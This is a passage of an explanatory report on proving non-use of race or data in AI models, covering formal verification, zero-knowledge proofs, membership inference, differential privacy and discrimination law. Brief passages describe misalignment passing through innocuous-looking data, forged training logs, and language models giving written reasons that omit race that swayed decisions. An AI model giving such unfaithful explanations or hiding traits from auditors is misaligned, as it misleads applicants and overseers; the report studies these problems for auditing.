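4. Continue until every region is settled or time runs out. Among the remaining applicants is a woman with a score of 1 and three years of experience, whom the network accepts, though it rejects the same application from a man.

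The computed ranges can be wider than the true ones. If a network computes x − x for x between 0 and 1, the result is always 0, but simple interval arithmetic gives −1 to 1. Kim and colleagues avoid this error by tracking formulas as well as ranges, but they must still approximate neurons that may be either on or off. The method can therefore fail to certify a region where gender has no effect, but any certificate it gives is correct.

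Urban and colleagues work backwards from a network's decisions to the inputs that produce them. Suppose a network denies credit to people over 60 who request more than 10,000, and approves everyone else. If we ignore age, the denied requests cover all amounts above 10,000 and the approved requests cover every amount. The two sets overlap above 10,000, so age affects the decision only for those amounts. They first divide the applications into regions where only a few neurons can switch on or off, which keeps the number of on-off patterns manageable. The lender can also choose zip code as the sensitive input, so the method can establish that a suspected proxy has no effect.

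### How large a network can be

Urban and colleagues trained networks of several sizes on census data and measured how much of the input space the analysis could finish. They also asked about a narrow group: single white blue-collar workers in the private sector, up to about 53 years old. These are the best results for each size:

| Hidden neurons | All possible people | The narrow group |
|---|---|---|
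| 20 | 99.9% | 100% |
| 80 | 61.4% | over 99.9% |
| 320 | 24.3% | 99.9% |
| 1,280 | No result within 13 hours | 99.9% |

A lender with a larger network could therefore get a proof for one kind of applicant much more easily than for everyone.

Kim and colleagues analyzed a network with 10,000 hidden neurons and only six inputs. The analysis settled every case in under two minutes: race made no difference for 97.6% of the possible inputs and changed the decision for the other 2.4%. For a network with 128 neurons but 13 inputs, they could certify only 19% of the input space. These percentages count possible combinations of inputs, most of which may never occur. One of the credit data sets allows more than 435 trillion combinations. A lender would want to weight regions of the input space by how many applicants fall into each, which Kim and colleagues say is a simple extension.

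They tested 32 networks and found counterexamples in all of them, including the 25 networks from *Fairify*. Zhang and Sun (2025) point out in *Correct-By-Construction* that *Fairify*'s own solver had found counterexamples in 19 of those 25 and left six undecided. So far, these methods have mostly shown that ordinary networks do depend on a protected attribute they receive.

Zhang and Sun respond by changing the training. They start with a network whose output provably can't be affected by the attribute. This is easy to verify at the start because the network doesn't yet have to be accurate. They then restrict the training updates so that it stays true as the network learns. But if an input can never change a model's output, a model without that input could give the same outputs. The finished network therefore offers the same protection as deleting the attribute's column from the data, and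 it can still use proxies for the attribute.

More recent tools cover more types of network, but not necessarily larger ones. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) certified networks of 24 and 50 hidden neurons, one person at a time. When only the sensitive attribute could vary, it certified 87% to 89% of people, in under a second each. If that attribute is yes-or-no, an auditor could check one person just by running the network twice. The certificates are more useful when the person's other features may vary too, because each one then covers many similar applicants. When the other features could vary by up to 0.1, the certified share fell to 22% for the smaller network and 27% for the larger one.

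### Why exact verification is hard

Better software won't remove the difficulty entirely, because checking noninterference for ReLU networks is co-NP-complete, as Wurm (2026) proves in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*. The fairness check that Chockler and Halpern analyzed is also co-NP-complete.

The proof turns logic puzzles into networks. For example, no choice of true and false for a and b makes all three parts of the formula "(a or b) and (not a or b) and (not b)" true. The corresponding network receives a and b as 1 or 0, counts how many parts are true, subtracts 2, and outputs the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise. At most two parts are ever true, so the output is always 0. If we drop the last part and subtract 1 instead, the output is 1 whenever b is true and 0 when only a is true, so it depends on the inputs.

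The same construction works for any such formula, and Wurm designs it so that fractional inputs can't produce a higher count than whole ones. If all the inputs are secret, the network satisfies noninterference exactly when the formula has no solution. A fast method for checking noninterference in every network could therefore also quickly decide whether any such formula has a solution, and nobody has found a fast method for that. This result concerns the worst case, and a lender's network may be much easier to check.

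Wurm also argues that exact noninterference is the wrong requirement for a trained network. If the protected attribute correlates with anything in the training data, the network will probably give the attribute a tiny weight and so fail the requirement by a margin too small to matter. This fits the counterexamples in all 32 networks. In lending, though, a tiny change in the score still reverses the decision for an applicant close enough to the cutoff.

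A weaker requirement is that changing the attribute never changes the score by more than some amount δ. In *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026) verify such limits by tracking the difference between two runs at each neuron. They tested the method on aircraft collision avoidance and image recognition, where every input may vary slightly. In a credit model, the two runs would differ only in race, so a similar method could bound how much race changes the score. An auditor could then focus on applicants whose scores lie within δ of the cutoff.

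### Race in free text

All of these proofs need a precise description of what changes in the input. This is easy for a column in a table, because the race field takes one of a few values and every other field stays the same. But nobody can write down every pair of essays or résumés that differ only in the applicant's race, which may show in a name, a dialect, a college or a club. A proof could show that swapping any of 500 names for any other never changes the decision, but it would not cover names outside that list or other signs of race.

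The networks are also different. Language models have billions of parameters and rely on attention, a mechanism that combines information from different parts of a text. Tumlin and colleagues' tool doesn't yet support attention.

*Lumos* (2025) certifies language models in a weaker sense. An analyst specifies prompts that differ only in, say, a person's gender. A program then adds the same randomly chosen opening to each version and uses a second model to judge whether the answers differ in meaning. The result is a statistical bound for that collection of prompts, like the bound from a paired test, and it also depends on the second model's judgment.

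### Linking a proof to the deployed model

A certificate applies to one set of weights, so a lender could certify one model and run another. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) proposed cryptographic tools that let an organization prove it followed a rule it had fixed in advance, without publishing the rule. Their earlier summary, *accountable algorithms* (2016), recommends that overseers decide which invariants they need to check. An invariant is a fact about a system that holds for every input, and noninterference is one example.

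For a credit model, the procedure could look like this:

1. The lender combines the model's weights with a secret random number, computes a short fingerprint of the result, and publishes it. This is a commitment. The fingerprint doesn't reveal the weights, and the lender can't feasibly find other weights with the same fingerprint.
2. An auditor examines the weights behind the fingerprint and certifies, for example, that age never changes the decision for loans under 10,000.
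3. For each application, the lender runs the model and produces a zero-knowledge proof of this statement: there are weights that match the published fingerprint and give this decision for this application.
4. The applicant or a regulator checks the proof using only the fingerprint, the application and the decision.

To build the proof, the lender first rewrites the whole computation as equations between whole numbers, with arithmetic modulo a large prime. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, explain the main techniques. Much of a neural network's computation consists of long sums, and a method called sumcheck can verify a sum of about a million terms in 20 rounds. In each round the lender sends a short polynomial, and the verifier checks it at a random point. Two different polynomials of degree 2 agree at two points at most, so a false polynomial has almost no chance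 of passing when the point is chosen from 2⁶¹ possibilities. For steps that aren't sums, the lender shows that every input-output pair appears in a table of correct pairs. Further masking hides the weights.

*NanoZK* (2026) divides the proof by layer. The provider computes a fingerprint of the activations after each layer and proves separately that each layer turned one set of activations into the next. The user also checks that the weights' fingerprint belongs to the announced model, and accepts the answer only if everything matches. Because the proofs are separate, many machines can produce them at once.

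A lender can prove the certified property without showing the weights to an auditor. *FairProof* does this for individual applicants, but according to *Certified but Private* (2026), it lists all the neurons' on-off patterns in advance, so the computation it needs grows exponentially with the number of neurons. The same paper presents PANDA, which proves robustness to small input changes for networks with hidden weights. Other systems, such as *FairZK* and *OATH*, prove statistics about groups, which is a different claim from non-use.

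A list of inputs without race and a proof for each decision establish that the race field played no part in the deployed model's decision. They don't establish that the inputs are accurate, that no input encodes race, or that staff followed the model's decision. In *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, the legal scholar Pauline Kim (2017) replied to Kroll and colleagues that technical tools alone can't prevent discriminatory outcomes, because the causes often lie in society rather than in the code.

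### What the proofs cost

Checking a proof takes milliseconds to seconds, but producing one can take far longer than running the model. Xia and colleagues collected these figures, which come from different hardware and settings and so are only roughly comparable:

| What the proof covers | System | Model size | Time to produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processing 2,048 tokens (pieces of text) | zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | 803 seconds |
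| Generating text | DeepProve | 124 million | 174 tokens per minute |
| Generating text | Attestable | 31 billion | 53 tokens per second |
| One fine-tuning step | VeriLoRA | 3 to 13 billion | 122 to 249 seconds |

*zkComposer* (2026) measured another system, zkGPT, on a machine with 192 processor cores. Generating 64 tokens took 0.095 seconds and proving them took 147.7 seconds, about 1,560 times as long. A typical credit model is far smaller than these language models, so a lender could probably produce a proof for every decision.

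*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a check that takes less computation than a full proof. The provider commits to all the activations from a run, then reveals only those along one path through the network. For Llama-2-7B, the commitment takes 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full proof by zkLLM. Unlike a full proof, this check reveals some activations and relies on the assumption that a different model's activations would differ detectably.

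Xia and colleagues also mention methods that don't need such proofs. One is secure hardware, which is fast but requires trust in its manufacturer. Another is having several providers run the same computation, which works if at least one of them is honest.

### Checking a model without seeing anyone's race

Comparing how a model treats racial groups requires data on applicants' race, which applicants may not want to give to the lender or the regulator. In *Blind Justice*, Kilbertus, Gascón and colleagues (2018) solve this by splitting the information between the two. Suppose an applicant's race is recorded as 1. The applicant picks a random digit, say 7, and sends it to the regulator. The lender receives 1 − 7 = −6, which is 4 modulo 10. Either digit alone is random and reveals nothing, but together they give 4 + 7 = 11, which is 1 modulo 10. The real system uses numbers up to 2⁶⁴.

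The lender and regulator then run a joint computation on the two halves, which reveals only whether the model passes the test. The paper's test compares the two groups' approval rates, so a model can pass it while using race, as the masked bank would. If the model passes, the same computation gives the regulator a fingerprint of the weights without revealing them.

An applicant who suspects that the lender switched models can ask the regulator to check. The lender enters its model into another joint computation, which confirms that the fingerprint matches and computes the decision again. If the result differs from what the applicant received, the lender used a different model. The check catches a switch only when someone challenges a decision on which the two models disagree. The scheme also requires that the lender and the regulator not pool their halves.

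### Why the weights do not reveal the training data

Race may have played a part in a model's training even if it is withheld when the model runs. A lender could train one model with a race column, use it to label thousands of applications, and train a second model on those labels without the column. AI developers face a related problem when someone asks them to show that a model didn't learn from a particular document or person's data.

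The finished weights can't establish which records the lender used, because different data can produce the same weights. Suppose a model has one weight, w, and a training record with value x has a gradient of w − x. Training averages the gradients over small batches. A batch with the values 1 and 3 has an average gradient of w − 2, and so does a batch with the values 2 and 2. Training on either batch gives the same model, so nobody can tell from w whether the lender used the record with the value 3.

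A developer asked to delete a record could leave the model unchanged and present a training log in which other records take its place. Thudi and colleagues call this forging in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021). They prove that forgeable data sets exist for the standard training method, under realistic assumptions about how the data were obtained. They conclude that deletion is well defined only as a property of the training process, and that auditors have to examine that process.

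Baluta and colleagues disputed how far this applies in practice. In 2023 they gave conditions under which no other batch of real records could have produced exactly the same update, and found that all the training checkpoints they sampled met them. The disagreement is largely about how closely a forgery must match the original weights. Earlier forgeries matched only approximately, and small errors grow as training continues. But an auditor who repeats a training run on different hardware usually has to accept small differences, so some approximate forgeries could pass. The auditor also needs the checkpoints, since Baluta and colleagues' result doesn't let anyone reconstruct the data from the final weights.

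### Membership inference

Membership inference means trying to determine from a model's behavior whether a given record was in its training data. Models often fit their training records slightly better than new ones, so an unusually small error on a record suggests that the model was trained on it. In stronger versions, the tester trains many similar models, some with the record and some without, and checks which group the tested model resembles.

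Membership inference, which tests whether a text was in the training data, works poorly on large language models. Duan and colleagues found in 2024 that common attacks barely did better than guessing for most of the models and texts they tested. One reason is that these models train on each text only a few times, among billions of others. Another is that texts outside the training data often share long passages with texts inside it. Hayes and colleagues later trained many reference models to build a much stronger attack, but its AUC was still below 0.7 in practical settings.

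To prove use, an accuser must also know how often the test would wrongly flag a record that the developer never used. Zhang and colleagues argued in 2024 that this rate can't be known for most data, because nobody has a copy of the model trained without the record. Comparing the record with newer texts doesn't help, since a model may predict newer texts less accurately even if it never trained on the record.

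One recommended test is to plant random data. For instance, an author could generate 1,000 random strings, publish one chosen at random, and keep the others secret. A model that never learned from the published string has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking it as the most familiar. A top ranking can therefore provide strong evidence of use, but the author has to prepare the strings before training.

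A failed attack is weak evidence of non-use. Suppose an attack flags 10% of the records in the training data and 1% of other records. If an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that the developer used a record, and the attack doesn't flag it, the auditor's estimate should fall only to 47.6%.

### Differential privacy

Instead of claiming that a model didn't use a record at all, a developer can limit how much any record could have mattered. Differential privacy, which Dwork, McSherry, Nissim and Smith introduced in 2006, defines such a limit. A randomized training procedure M has it with parameter ε if, for any two data sets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible models,

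P(M(D) in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) in S)

With ε = 0.1, the factor is about 1.105. If the lender has a 20% chance of training a model that rejects you when your record is left out of the training data, the chance when it is included must be between 18.1% and 22.1%. The limit also applies to membership inference. An attack that wrongly flags 1% of unused records can correctly flag at most 1.105% of used ones. So when a developer trains with strong differential privacy, membership inference should fail even on records the developer used.

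One way to meet this limit is to randomly record some people's answers incorrectly. Suppose a lender records each applicant's race correctly with probability 52.5% and otherwise records the other of two races. Either entry is then at most 0.525/0.475 = 1.105 times as likely for one race as for the other, so a single entry reveals almost nothing. But with 100,000 entries, the lender can estimate each group's share with a standard error of about 3 percentage points, because the random errors average out.

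Differential privacy limits the influence of one person's record, but not of a pattern that many records share, so it can't establish that a model doesn't use race. With ε = 0.1, the limit for 100 records is e¹⁰, a factor of about 22,000, which is hardly a limit. A lender could train with this ε on a million applications and still get a model that rejects Black applicants because of their race. Setting ε to 0 would prevent this, but then the model couldn't learn anything from the data.

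For neural networks, developers usually limit the size of each record's gradient and add random noise to the total. This gives a slightly weaker guarantee, which lets the probabilities differ by a small extra amount, δ. In 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter language model trained with ε of at most 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. This allows a factor e^ε of up to about 7.4, which is far from negligible. A document that spans several sequences gets less protection.

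Nobody can confirm from the weights that a developer added the noise. Xia and colleagues describe VeriDP, which proves in zero knowledge that every training step limited the size of the gradients and added the declared noise. It has handled models with up to 11.2 million parameters, taking 0.34 to 8.5 seconds per record on one processor core.

### Proving which data trained a model

In 2023 Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed protocols that let a developer give a verifier evidence of which data produced a model. The developer hands over the data, the code and a series of checkpoints saved during training. The verifier repeats some training segments and checks that each leads from one checkpoint to the next. The verifier also tests whether each checkpoint fits the data from the preceding segment unusually well, since networks tend to memorize their most recent training data. If the developer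 lists data it didn't use, this effect should be missing for that data.

Repeating only some segments saves computation, but the verifier can miss small additions. If a developer used prohibited data in one of 100 segments and the verifier repeats ten at random, the verifier has a 90% chance of missing it. The memory test helps find data that the log lists falsely, but it is less useful for finding extra data because the verifier doesn't know what to look for.

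Zero-knowledge proofs can cover every training step and keep the data secret. At VeriLoRA's speed, proving 1,000 fine-tuning steps would take 34 to 69 hours. A full training run for a large language model has far more steps, each on much more data, so these proofs are currently realistic only for fine-tuning and small models.

According to Xia and colleagues, *zkLLMPoT* (2026) avoids this overhead by instead certifying that a committed model reaches a claimed level of performance on inputs the auditor chooses, regardless of how long training took. The proof takes about 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters, a figure obtained by adding separate measurements for each type of operation. Such a proof can expose a developer who never trained the promised model, but it doesn't establish which data the developer used.

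A lender that can prove every step of training could show that a particular record wasn't used. It would commit to a sorted list of the fingerprints of all training records and prove that training used only those records. It could then show that a record isn't on the list by revealing the two adjacent entries that its fingerprint would fall between. Inspecting the weights couldn't establish that the record was absent. But changing one digit of a record gives it a completely different fingerprint, so the proof doesn't rule out near copies.

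### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Data can also carry information that nobody would recognize, which Cloud and colleagues called subliminal learning in 2025. They instructed a language model, GPT-4.1 nano, to love owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. They then removed everything except the numbers and fine-tuned another copy of the original model on them. When asked for its favorite animal, the original model named the owl 12% of the time, while the copy trained on the numbers did so more than 60% of the time.

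Harmful behavior transferred in the same way. After training on filtered numbers from a misaligned model, the copy gave misaligned answers to almost 10% of ordinary questions, compared with less than 1% for control models. Language models that examined the data could not reliably detect the trait. The effect mostly disappeared when the two models were built from different base models, which suggests that the numbers didn't contain a message about owls that any reader could decode.

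A short calculation shows why a shared origin matters. Suppose the first model, the teacher, differs from the original by a small change Δ in its weights. On any input, its output differs from the original's by about JΔ, where J describes how the output changes with each weight. If a copy of the original takes a small training step of size η to match the teacher's output, its weights move by ηJᵀJΔ. The dot product of this movement with Δ is η‖JΔ‖², which is never negative, so the step doesn't move the copy away from the teacher, whatever the input is about.

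A lender could run into this problem with data from another model. Suppose a vendor trains a language model to favor white applicants, and the lender fine-tunes another copy of the same original model on the biased model's answers to unrelated questions. Even if a search of those answers finds no references to race, the lender's model could still acquire some of the preference. Nobody has tested this case, but the possibility means that a lender can't rely on searching the data alone and should also record which models generated it.

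### What the records have to include

Process records can prove things that no inspection of the finished model can, but only if they are complete and were made at the right time. In the one-weight example, a lender that trained on the values 1 and 3 could afterwards produce a valid proof for a run on 2 and 2, because that run gives the same weight. To prevent this, the lender should commit to its data before training, and a random number that it can't choose should determine the order of the records.

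Even then, the lender could have computed the value 2 in advance by averaging the prohibited record with another. The proof would correctly show that the training run excluded the prohibited record, even though the data contained information from it. The training records therefore have to trace each value to its origin, much as a party legally required to prove an independent source has to account for how it found its evidence.

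The evidence also has to cover the models that the lender discarded. Suppose a lender trains 100 models on data without race, each from a different random starting point, and deploys the one that rejects the most Black applicants. Every proof about the deployed model's training and decisions would be valid. The lender used race only to choose among the 100 models, and an auditor could discover this only from a record of the other 99 and of how the lender compared them.

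## How courts decide whether a protected attribute was used

A court in a discrimination case usually has to decide why a particular person lost a job, a promotion or a loan. The evidence is incomplete, so the result often depends on which side has to prove what.

US law distinguishes disparate treatment (treating someone worse because of a protected attribute) from disparate impact (a neutral practice with unequal and unjustified effects). European law calls these direct and indirect discrimination (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2020, *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence*). A claim of non-use is mainly a defense against an accusation of disparate treatment, because a practice can have a disparate impact without using the attribute. Chien, Zink and Chen (2025) note in *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations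 of Algorithmic Discrimination* that papers on algorithmic fairness often equate disparate treatment with the use of a protected variable. This leaves out intent, which American courts also require.

### But-for cause

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate against anyone "because of" race, color, religion, sex or national origin. In *Bostock v. Clayton County, Georgia* (2020), the U.S. Supreme Court interpreted "because of" using but-for cause, meaning a factor without which the decision would have been different. To find one, a court should "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes", which applies the logic of a paired test to one person.

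An event can have several but-for causes. If one driver runs a red light and another fails to signal a turn, both may be but-for causes of the collision. An employer therefore can't avoid liability just by citing another reason for its decision, and the protected attribute doesn't have to be the main reason. A chart that ranks race last among 40 features by importance doesn't rule out race as a but-for cause.

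One of the 15 enforcement actions that Chien and colleagues studied concerned iTutor's recruiting software, which allegedly rejected women over 55 and men over 60. Under such a rule, a 57-year-old woman would get through if she were younger or if she were a man, so her age and sex are both but-for causes of her rejection. Only age is a but-for cause for a 62-year-old woman, because the software would also reject a 62-year-old man.

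The test also applies to individuals, not groups. In *Bostock*, the Court imagines an employer who fires Hannah for being insufficiently feminine and Bob for being insufficiently masculine. The employer has treated men and women about equally but has broken the law twice. An employer likewise could not defend a model like GPT-5.4-mini by pointing out that its reversals in favor of white and Black names nearly balance.

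Accuracy is no defense either. The Court cites *Manhart*, an earlier case in which an employer required women to pay more into a pension fund because women live longer on average. The statistics were correct and the employer had no hostility toward women, but it still violated Title VII because any individual woman might die as early as a man. An employer whose model uses sex to improve its predictions is in a similar position.

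### What the court holds fixed

Gerald Bostock, a child welfare advocate, lost his job with Clayton County soon after joining a gay softball league. The employers in his case and two related ones argued that firing people for being gay or transgender was not sex discrimination. They disagreed with the employees partly about which facts a court should keep the same when it imagines an employee of the other sex.

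Let S be an employee's sex and T the sex the employee is attracted to. An employer that fires gay employees fires anyone for whom S = T. If we change S and hold T fixed, a man attracted to men becomes a woman attracted to men, and she keeps her job. We could instead describe the same people by S and their sexual orientation, O. If we change S and hold O fixed, the gay man becomes a lesbian, and the employer fires her too. The employer's rule is the same in both descriptions, but sex is a but-for cause only in the first.

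In Bostock v. Clayton County, the majority held attraction to men fixed and changed only the employee's sex, while the employers wanted to hold sexual orientation fixed. The majority compared the employers' argument to that of a company that hires only men as mechanics and only women as secretaries. When the company rejects a woman who applies to be a mechanic, it could say that it did so because she failed to conform to traditional gender roles, and that it would also reject a man who applied to be a secretary. Nobody would accept this defense, but it holds "conformity" fixed just as the employers wanted to hold orientation fixed. An auditor choosing columns for a data set faces the same problem, because holding fixed a column that already combines sex with something else can make a paired test show no difference even when the model uses sex.

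The Court also reasoned that an employer can be liable even if it never learns the attribute. Suppose an application form has a single box for applicants who are "either black or Catholic", and the employer rejects everyone who ticks it. The employer doesn't know any applicant's race, but it still makes hiring depend on race. A record that a model never received a race column would therefore not protect an employer that deliberately built race into another column.

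This example also exposes a gap in the but-for test. The Court did not discuss an applicant who is both Black and Catholic. That applicant would tick the box, and would still tick it if only their race or only their religion were different. Changing one attribute at a time therefore finds no but-for cause, just as flipping one of the three copies never changed the majority.

Lenders can also face the but-for test under an 1866 law, now Section 1981 of Title 42, that gives everyone the same right to make contracts "as is enjoyed by white citizens". In *Comcast Corp. v. National Association of African American-Owned Media* (2020), a Black-owned television company sued Comcast for refusing to carry its channels. Comcast cited low demand and limited bandwidth. An appeals court would have let the case continue if race had plausibly played "some role". The Supreme Court instead held that the plaintiff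 must plausibly allege from the start, and eventually prove, that race was a but-for cause. Under this test, the question is what would have happened if the plaintiff had been white.

### Factors that did not decide the outcome

A decision-maker can hold a protected attribute against someone it would have rejected anyway. The Supreme Court addressed this problem in a free-speech case, *Mt. Healthy City School District v. Doyle* (1977). A school board refused to rehire a teacher, citing his call to a radio station about a dress code and his obscene gestures at students. The Constitution protected the call but not the gestures. The Court held that the teacher first had to show that his protected speech was a motivating factor. The board could then win by proving that it would have made the same decision without the speech. If the board didn't have this defense, an employee with a bad record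 could become harder to dismiss by saying something controversial.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Price Waterhouse v. Hopkins* (1989) brought a similar rule into employment discrimination law. Ann Hopkins was the only woman among 88 candidates for partnership at an accounting firm, and had helped the firm win a contract worth about $25 million. One partner suggested "a course at charm school", and another advised her to dress more femininely and wear makeup. But partners also complained about how she treated staff, and the trial judge found that the firm had not invented these complaints.

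Six justices agreed that the firm had to prove that it would probably have made the same decision without considering her sex, but they disagreed about what evidence it needed. Four seemed to require objective evidence in most cases, while Justice White thought credible testimony from the employer could be enough. An employer can't rerun a human committee's vote, but it can remove the attribute from an application and rerun a model that gives the same answer every time. The result is much better evidence than anyone's testimony about what they would have done.

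Congress changed the rule two years later in the Civil Rights Act of 1991. An employee now establishes a violation by showing that a protected attribute was "a motivating factor", even if other factors also motivated the decision. An employer that proves it would have made the same decision anyway no longer avoids liability, but it does not have to pay damages or give the employee the job.

To see how these rules differ, suppose an employer hires everyone who scores at least 70 and deliberately programs its model to subtract 5 points from Black applicants. Dana and Lee are both Black. Before the deduction, Dana has 72 points and Lee has 60.

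| | Dana | Lee |
|---|---|---|
| Final score | 67, rejected | 55, rejected |
| Decision without the deduction | Hired | Rejected |
| But-for cause (Section 1981) | Wins | Probably loses |
| *Price Waterhouse* rule (1989) | Wins | Loses if the employer proves the same decision |
| Title VII since 1991 | Wins, and can get damages or the job | Wins, but can get only a declaration, an order to stop and some legal fees |

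Lee would probably lose under Section 1981, but not certainly, because *Comcast* left open whether the law protects only the final contract or also the process leading to it. Justice Ginsburg argued in a separate opinion that it covers the process, and gave the example of a lender that requires one reference letter from white borrowers and five from Black ones. If she is right, Lee can point out that race was a but-for cause of the deduction. An audit of hiring decisions alone would show that race had no effect on Lee, while an audit of the scores would show an effect of 5 points.

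### Proving a hidden motive

Few employers write a deduction for race into their software. Most plaintiffs have to prove their case from circumstantial evidence, and courts often organize it with a framework from *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green* (1973). The U.S. Supreme Court's *Ames v. Ohio Dept. of Youth Services* (2025) describes three steps:

1. The employee presents a prima facie case, which is enough evidence to support an inference of discrimination. For instance, she applied for an open position, was qualified, and lost it in circumstances that suggest discrimination.
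2. The employer states a legitimate reason for its decision.
3. The employee gets an opportunity to show that this reason was a pretext, meaning a false explanation that covers up discrimination.

In the original case, the company refused to rehire Percy Green, a Black mechanic, and cited his part in an illegal protest that blocked roads to its plant. The Supreme Court accepted this as a legitimate reason but said Green could try to show it was a pretext, for example with evidence that the company had kept white employees who did comparably serious things.

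The employee bears the burden of persuading the court throughout, as *Ames* emphasizes. At the second step of what lawyers call "burden-shifting", the employer only has to offer a reason and some evidence for it. It never has to prove that it didn't discriminate. In *Price Waterhouse*, by contrast, an employer had to prove its defense once the employee had shown an unlawful motive, as the U.S. Department of Justice's brief in *Desert Palace, Inc. v. Costa* explains.

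An employer that uses a model can easily give a reason for rejecting an applicant, such as a score below the cutoff. The applicant might show that this was a pretext by finding white applicants whom the employer hired with lower scores. But if the employer applied the cutoff to everyone, its explanation is true, and the applicant has to ask why the score was low. A language model's written reasons may not answer that, because Karvonen and Marks found that they can leave out race even when it changed the decision. Such reasons are misleading even if nobody at the company lied.

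A false reason also doesn't prove discrimination by itself. In *St. Mary's Honor Center v. Hicks* (1993), the trial judge didn't believe the employer's reasons for firing a Black supervisor, but thought the real motive might have been personal dislike. The Supreme Court held that a judge who disbelieves the employer may infer discrimination but doesn't have to. Likewise, an auditor who finds that a model's stated reasons are wrong knows that something else affected the decision, but still has to find out whether it was race.

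*Ames* concerned the first step. Marlean Ames, a heterosexual woman, lost a promotion to a lesbian and later her own position to a gay man. Some courts required plaintiffs from majority groups to present extra evidence that their employer was unusual in discriminating against the majority. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this requirement because Title VII protects "any individual". Several recent studies found that language models favor Black or female candidates. White or male applicants who sue over such a model now have the same initial burden as anyone else.

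The framework may not last. Justice Thomas, joined by Justice Gorsuch, wrote in *Ames* that it has no basis in the text of Title VII. He also objected that it asks too much of employees by requiring them to show that the employer's reason was false, since under the 1991 Act they can win even if that reason also played a part. *Stripping Title VII Down to Its Bare Essentials* (2025) predicts that without the framework, judges would dismiss far fewer cases before trial. The Court has so far declined to reconsider the framework, including in January 2026 (Employment Law Worldview, *Rethinking Summary Judgment in Employment Discrimination Litigation*, 2026) and again in October (Law360, *Justices Won't Take Up Fired Black Counselor's Bias Suit*).

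The Congressional Research Service's *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2026) reports that courts have also applied *McDonnell Douglas* to housing, contracts and other areas. *McDonnell Douglas* fits lending less well. In *Latimore v. Citibank* (1998), a federal appeals court refused to apply it to a mortgage application because borrowers don't usually compete for one loan the way candidates compete for one job. If a bank rejects a Black applicant, there may be no white applicant who got that loan instead.

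### When the employer must prove non-use

In the European Union and the United Kingdom, an employer or lender may have to prove that it did not discriminate. The EU's Race Equality Directive of 2000 requires claimants to establish facts from which a court may presume discrimination. The respondent must then prove that it did not breach equal treatment. Under section 136 of the UK's Equality Act 2010, if the facts would allow a court to find discrimination in the absence of another explanation, the court must do so unless the respondent shows that it did not discriminate.

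If the evidence is evenly balanced on whether race affected a decision, the employee loses under *McDonnell Douglas*, but in Britain the employer loses if the employee has cleared the first stage. These rules correspond to the two presumptions that Cen and Alur describe for audits.

The employer's burden can be heavy. In *Igen v Wong* (2005), the English Court of Appeal endorsed guidance that the employer must prove that the protected attribute was "in no sense whatsoever" a ground for the treatment. An employer would therefore not meet this burden by showing that race had a low importance score or that another factor mattered more. Rerunning the application with a different race would not be enough either, because the model could infer race from the rest of the file.

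Reaching the second stage can still be difficult for claimants. Zuiderveen Borgesius gives the example of a customer whose loan application is automatically refused on a bank's website. The customer can't see why, or whether the bank refuses a disproportionate share of women. In *Royal Mail v Efobi* (2021), a Nigerian-born postman with computing qualifications had applied unsuccessfully for more than 30 jobs within the company. He had no evidence about the race of the successful candidates, and the UK Supreme Court upheld the rejection of his claim.

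European courts sometimes ease the claimant's burden of proof when the employer controls the information. In *Danfoss* (1989), workers at a Danish company could not tell how it calculated their pay supplements, and men earned 6.85% more than women on average. The European Court of Justice held that if a pay system completely lacks transparency, and women in a relatively large group earn less on average, the employer has to prove that the system does not discriminate. In *Meister* (2012), the same court held that a rejected applicant has no right to know whom the company hired, but that the company's refusal to give any information can count toward a presumption of discrimination. A lender with an opaque model could easily be in the same position as the employer in *Danfoss*.

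### Proving an independent source

American prosecutors sometimes have to prove non-use. The Fifth Amendment protects people from having to testify against themselves, but the government can compel testimony if it promises not to use it against the witness. In *Kastigar v. United States* (1972), the Supreme Court held that this promise must also cover anything derived from the testimony, such as a lead to another witness. If the government later prosecutes the witness, it must prove that all its evidence came from a legitimate source wholly independent of the compelled testimony.

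Justice Marshall doubted that this would work. He argued that information can take a long and winding path through a large investigation, so even an honest prosecutor can't be certain that nobody used the testimony.

*United States v. North* (1990) tested the rule. Oliver North, a former White House aide, had testified to Congress about the Iran-Contra affair on national television in 1987, under a grant of immunity. The prosecutors sealed the evidence they had already collected and avoided news about his testimony. A jury convicted North on three counts. But many of the trial witnesses had watched him testify, and the appeals court held that if his testimony had refreshed their memories or shaped what they said, the prosecution had indirectly used it. The court set aside the convictions and ordered the trial judge to go through the evidence "line-by-line and item-by-item". Chief Judge Wald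 dissented and thought the trial had been fair. At the new hearing, a central witness, Robert McFarlane, said that North's testimony had influenced his own, and the prosecutor dropped the case in 1991.

An AI developer would make the same mistake as the prosecutors if it kept a prohibited document out of its training data but included the output of another model that had trained on the document.

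In *United States v. Allen* (2017), another appeals court considered how to show that a witness had not used testimony he had read. British regulators had compelled two former bank traders to testify, and a key witness against them in the American case had read their testimony. He said that his evidence came from his own experience. The court held that such a general denial wasn't enough, noted that his account had changed in important ways after he read the testimony, and dismissed the charges. The most useful evidence was therefore a record of what he had said before reading it. For a model, the equivalent would be a version saved before it could have encountered the prohibited information.

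Courts disagree about whether prosecutors may use compelled testimony in ways that don't produce evidence, such as planning their questions. In *United States v. McDaniel* (1973), a prosecutor had read the defendant's immunized testimony before he knew about the immunity. The court concluded that he could not wholly remove it from his mind, and that the government therefore could not prove non-use. In effect, the court treated access as use. Other appeals courts have held that having read the testimony does not by itself rule out a prosecution.

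### Knowing and using in insider trading

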